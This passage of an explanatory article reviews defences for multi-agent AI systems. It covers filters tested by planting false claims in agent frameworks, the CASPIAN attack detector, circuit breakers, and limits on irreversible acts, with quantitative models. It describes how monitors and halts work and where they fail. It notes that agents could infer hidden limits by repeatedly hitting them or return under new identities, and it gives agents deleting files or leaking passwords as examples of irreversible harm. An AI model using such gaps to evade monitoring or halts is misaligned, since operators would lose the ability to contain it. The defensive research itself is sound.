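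Developers usually pay for language models by the token, a short piece of text that the model processes. Most of the filter's token cost comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The filter has three modes for handling these claims. Xie and colleagues tested the modes on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with about 1,080 runs per mode. In each run, they planted one false claim and checked whether it appeared in the final result.

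| Mode | Claims the record can't settle | Runs where the claim stayed out of the result | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (separate test) | – | 2% | – | 7,400 | 41 |
| Speed | Passed on with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | Checked if they come from a central agent | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | All checked | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

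The 2% baseline makes the defence look slightly better than it is. In a third of the defended runs, the planted claim was plainly worded, and such claims rarely spread anyway. Judging from the undefended runs, about a third of results would have stayed clean with the same mix of claims and no defence. The effect is still large for claims worded to seem trustworthy, where the three modes kept 86%, 90% and 93% of results clean, compared with about 2% without a defence.

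The defense also performed below its average against some types of claims. On LangGraph, the Speed mode stopped only 58% of claims presented as company policy or similar. All three modes stopped 77% of those presented as security warnings, so extra checking made no difference against the latter.

Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that quarantines bad claims and sends messages back, only 3% of results stayed clean, although the runs used about 35,000 tokens. The amount of text blocked at once also mattered. AGrail, a rival guard, replaced whole messages that it judged unsafe, which kept 79% of results clean but left only 11% of runs with a usable, uninfected result. On AutoGen, it replaced whole messages even when the claims were plainly worded, though such claims hardly ever spread there. Only 8% of those runs gave a usable result, compared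 with 97% when agents reviewed their own work.

Xie and colleagues report no runs without a planted claim, so the filter's rate of false alarms is unknown. Their figure of 2.3% is the share of unsupported claims that the first check wrongly accepts, not the rate of false alarms. Of the runs with plainly worded claims, where there was little infection to stop, between 92% and 100% ended with a usable, uninfected result, so false alarms ruined at most about 8%. A usable result could still lack true claims that the filter had removed.

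Other conditions favoured the defence. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base that the filter consulted. They also planted the errors, and an error that the checking model tends to make would be harder to catch. The runs were also short. On AutoGen, the filter cut the fitted spread rate from 0.26 to 0.05, but their own condition for growth still held, with the number of affected agents growing by about 15% each round. That number would double every five rounds, so errors could still spread through most of a network that runs for weeks.

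### Detecting a spreading attack

A detector could save money by turning on expensive checks only when something seems to be spreading. The detector in *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates, after every turn, how well each agent's activity predicts what the others do next, across messages, shared memory, tools and code execution. It raises an alarm when this influence grows and previously separate paths of influence start to change together.

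They tested it on 2,908 records of agents at work, about three quarters of which contained an attack. On AutoGen, it detected 86.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 64.5% for the best competing method that also worked during the run. It caught 79.2% within five turns and added less than 1% to the running time. It also identifies the agent where the attack probably started, and was right in up to 86% of cases.

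In ordinary use, most alarms would probably be false. If one run in 100 contained an attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 87 true alarms and 495 false ones, so 15% of alarms would be real. Five turns may also be too slow for a small group. In the frameworks where all agents read every message, the planted error in *From Spark to Fire* reached every agent within about three steps. The test also used deliberate attacks, and accidental errors might be harder to detect.

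### Proposed circuit breakers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for a controlled market in which agents trade services with one another. The triggers would include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and a surge in new tools. The first response would be higher fees or a limit on how often particular agents can act, and it could escalate to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

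The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, also want to keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents. Secrecy could weaken any magnet effect, though agents that repeatedly hit a limit could work out where it is.

These triggers work better for a flash crash than for a false figure. The retailer's agents, for example, exchange no more messages than usual when the demand figure is wrong. But a busy shopping day could raise the number of transactions enough to trigger a halt when nothing is wrong.

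A limit on how fast agents act can do more than delay a cascade, but only if corrections keep their usual speed. Suppose an agent with a false figure misleads six others an hour until someone corrects it, on average after 12 minutes. The branching ratio is then 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. If a limit reduces six to four an hour, the ratio falls to 0.8. But if other agents make the corrections and the limit slows them by a third too, each error lasts 18 minutes and the ratio stays at 1.2. Delaying transactions works the same way, so a developer should exempt the agents that check and correct errors.

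In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that each company set hard limits on its own agents' rate of action, total spending and use of tools. They warn that choosing the thresholds is difficult. For agents on the open internet, they also discuss monitoring the whole population by mapping which agents influence which and looking for concentrations of capability, but the infrastructure for this does not exist yet.

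### Who could measure the trigger and who could halt

Inside one company, the same people can read the agents' logs and stop the agents, but no single organisation can do both for every agent when agents from several companies interact.

| Organisation | What it can measure | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the agents | Its own agents' messages, actions and spending | Its own agents |
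| Operator of a shared marketplace | Transactions in the marketplace | Access to the marketplace |
| Provider of a language model | Requests from all its customers | Access to its models |
| Company whose servers the agents use | Requests that reach its servers | Access to its servers |

In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face could only lock the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI could stop them but did not do so until a week later.

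Model providers have the widest reach, since a provider could cut off thousands of customers' agents at once. However, the cutoff would be a common-cause failure for every customer whose agents were working properly, and it would not affect agents running on self-hosted models.

Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent in the market to have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, so that a halt stops the right agents. They would also track the tasks an agent hands to others, because stopping the agent doesn't stop those tasks. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has the authority to make all agents on the open internet have such an identity. A blocked agent could return under a new identity.

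The legal position is also unclear. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can halt a cascade that runs through shared infrastructure, and operators have no forum for acting together. An operator that ordered a halt might be liable for the interruption. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because their members accept the rules on halts in advance. Companies that join a shared marketplace for agents could do the same, so a marketplace is a more realistic place to start than the open internet.

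### Acts that nobody can undo

Halting agents is of little use if the damage is already permanent. Nagaraj and Lee turn this point into a mathematical result: against an irreversible event, the chance of disaster is the same under every policy for monitoring agents and intervening while they run. Suppose a fleet commits such acts at random at an average rate h. The chance of at least one by time T is

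1 − e^(−hT)

If the daily rate h is 0.001, the chance of the act occurring within a year is 31%. Monitoring and intervention can't change this chance unless they can change h. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only measures taken in advance help, such as removing an agent's ability to commit the act.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so its usefulness depends on how many real acts fit them. Elsewhere in the same work, Nagaraj and Lee treat review as lowering the rate of harmful actions. Review fails against irreversible acts because Nagaraj and Lee assume it cannot intercept them. That assumption is realistic for an agent that posts a password publicly, since other people may copy it within seconds. It is less realistic for large payments, deletions and software releases, which a company can hold before they take effect.

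Suppose the company holds each such act for 24 hours and reviewers take an exponentially distributed time, averaging 12 hours, to notice a bad one. They catch 86% of bad acts, and the yearly chance of disaster falls from 31% to about 5%. If 40% of bad acts look fine to the reviewers no matter how long they have, the chance falls only to 16%. Without reviewers, the delay doesn't reduce the chance at all. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest human approval before agents' outputs affect the outside world, but warn that the volume could become too great for people to check.

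A designer has to build in a delay beforehand, and someone has to use that time while the system is running, so a delay is partly a preventive measure and partly a runtime control. This makes the disagreement with Nagaraj and Lee smaller than it first appears. Their result is a good argument against relying on a circuit breaker where an agent can take instant, irreversible actions.

Expanding an agent's permissions in stages reduces the damage even when nobody can intercept its first action. An agent that wants to delete 10,000 customer records might be allowed to delete only 100 until a person has checked the result. A permanent mistake is just as likely, but the first one destroys only 1% as many records. The agent has to wait at every stage, which would be unacceptable for some urgent work.

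The premise is also weaker for cascades than for single acts. If a false instruction leads 50 agents to delete their files one after another, a breaker that halts the network after the fifth deletion saves the other 45 sets of files, though a breaker triggered only by damage can never save the first set.

### Lowering the branching ratio or capping the size

A breaker can make each failure cause fewer others, or it can halt the whole network once a cascade reaches a fixed size. In the earlier Poisson branching model, with 1,000 agents and a branching ratio of 1.2, extra checks that catch a third of the errors now getting through would lower the ratio to 0.8. The table compares using these checks from the start with halting the network once 50 agents have failed.

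| | No breaker | Ratio lowered to 0.8 | Halt at 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 102 | 5 | 19 |
| Median | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that at least 50 agents fail | 32% | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that at least 100 agents fail | 31% | 1 in 700 | 0 |

Without a breaker, 31% of initial errors grow into large cascades, which reach about 314 agents on average. Lowering the ratio prevents nearly all of them. The cap guarantees that no cascade exceeds 50 agents, but about one initial error in three halts the network. The cap also leaves the ratio at 1.2, so the cascade, like a metastable failure, will probably resume after the restart unless someone first removes the false claims.

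Timing matters more for the extra checks if they start only after an alarm. Suppose they begin when ten agents have failed but not yet passed on their errors. At a ratio of 0.8, each of the ten leads to four more failures on average, or 40 in all. Without the checks, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten starts a cascade that takes off.

The cap has an advantage over the checks because it works even when the branching ratio is unknown. If the true ratio were 1.6, the same checks would lower it only to 1.07, and about 12% of initial errors would still start cascades that don't die out on their own. A cautious developer could use both and set the cap high enough that it rarely takes effect.

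A false alarm usually wastes less work if it triggers extra checks rather than a halt. Suppose an hour of extra checks slows the 1,000 agents by a fifth, which loses 200 agent-hours, while an hour's halt loses 1,000. Suppose also that each failure takes ten agent-hours to repair, and that the alarm sounds when 50 agents have failed, ten of them just before it sounds. If a cascade really is under way, doing nothing leads to about 264 more failures and extra checks to about 40, while a halt followed by a proper clean-up prevents any more.

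| Response | Cost of an alarm | Saving if the alarm is real | Worth it if the share of real alarms exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks | 200 agent-hours | 2,240 agent-hours | 9% |
| Halt | 1,000 agent-hours | 2,640 agent-hours | 38% |

In the earlier example for CASPIAN, 15% of alarms were real. With these illustrative costs, an operator should respond to an alarm with extra checks and halt the network only after finding further evidence. If the failures could cause permanent damage, an immediate halt could be worthwhile even at 15%.
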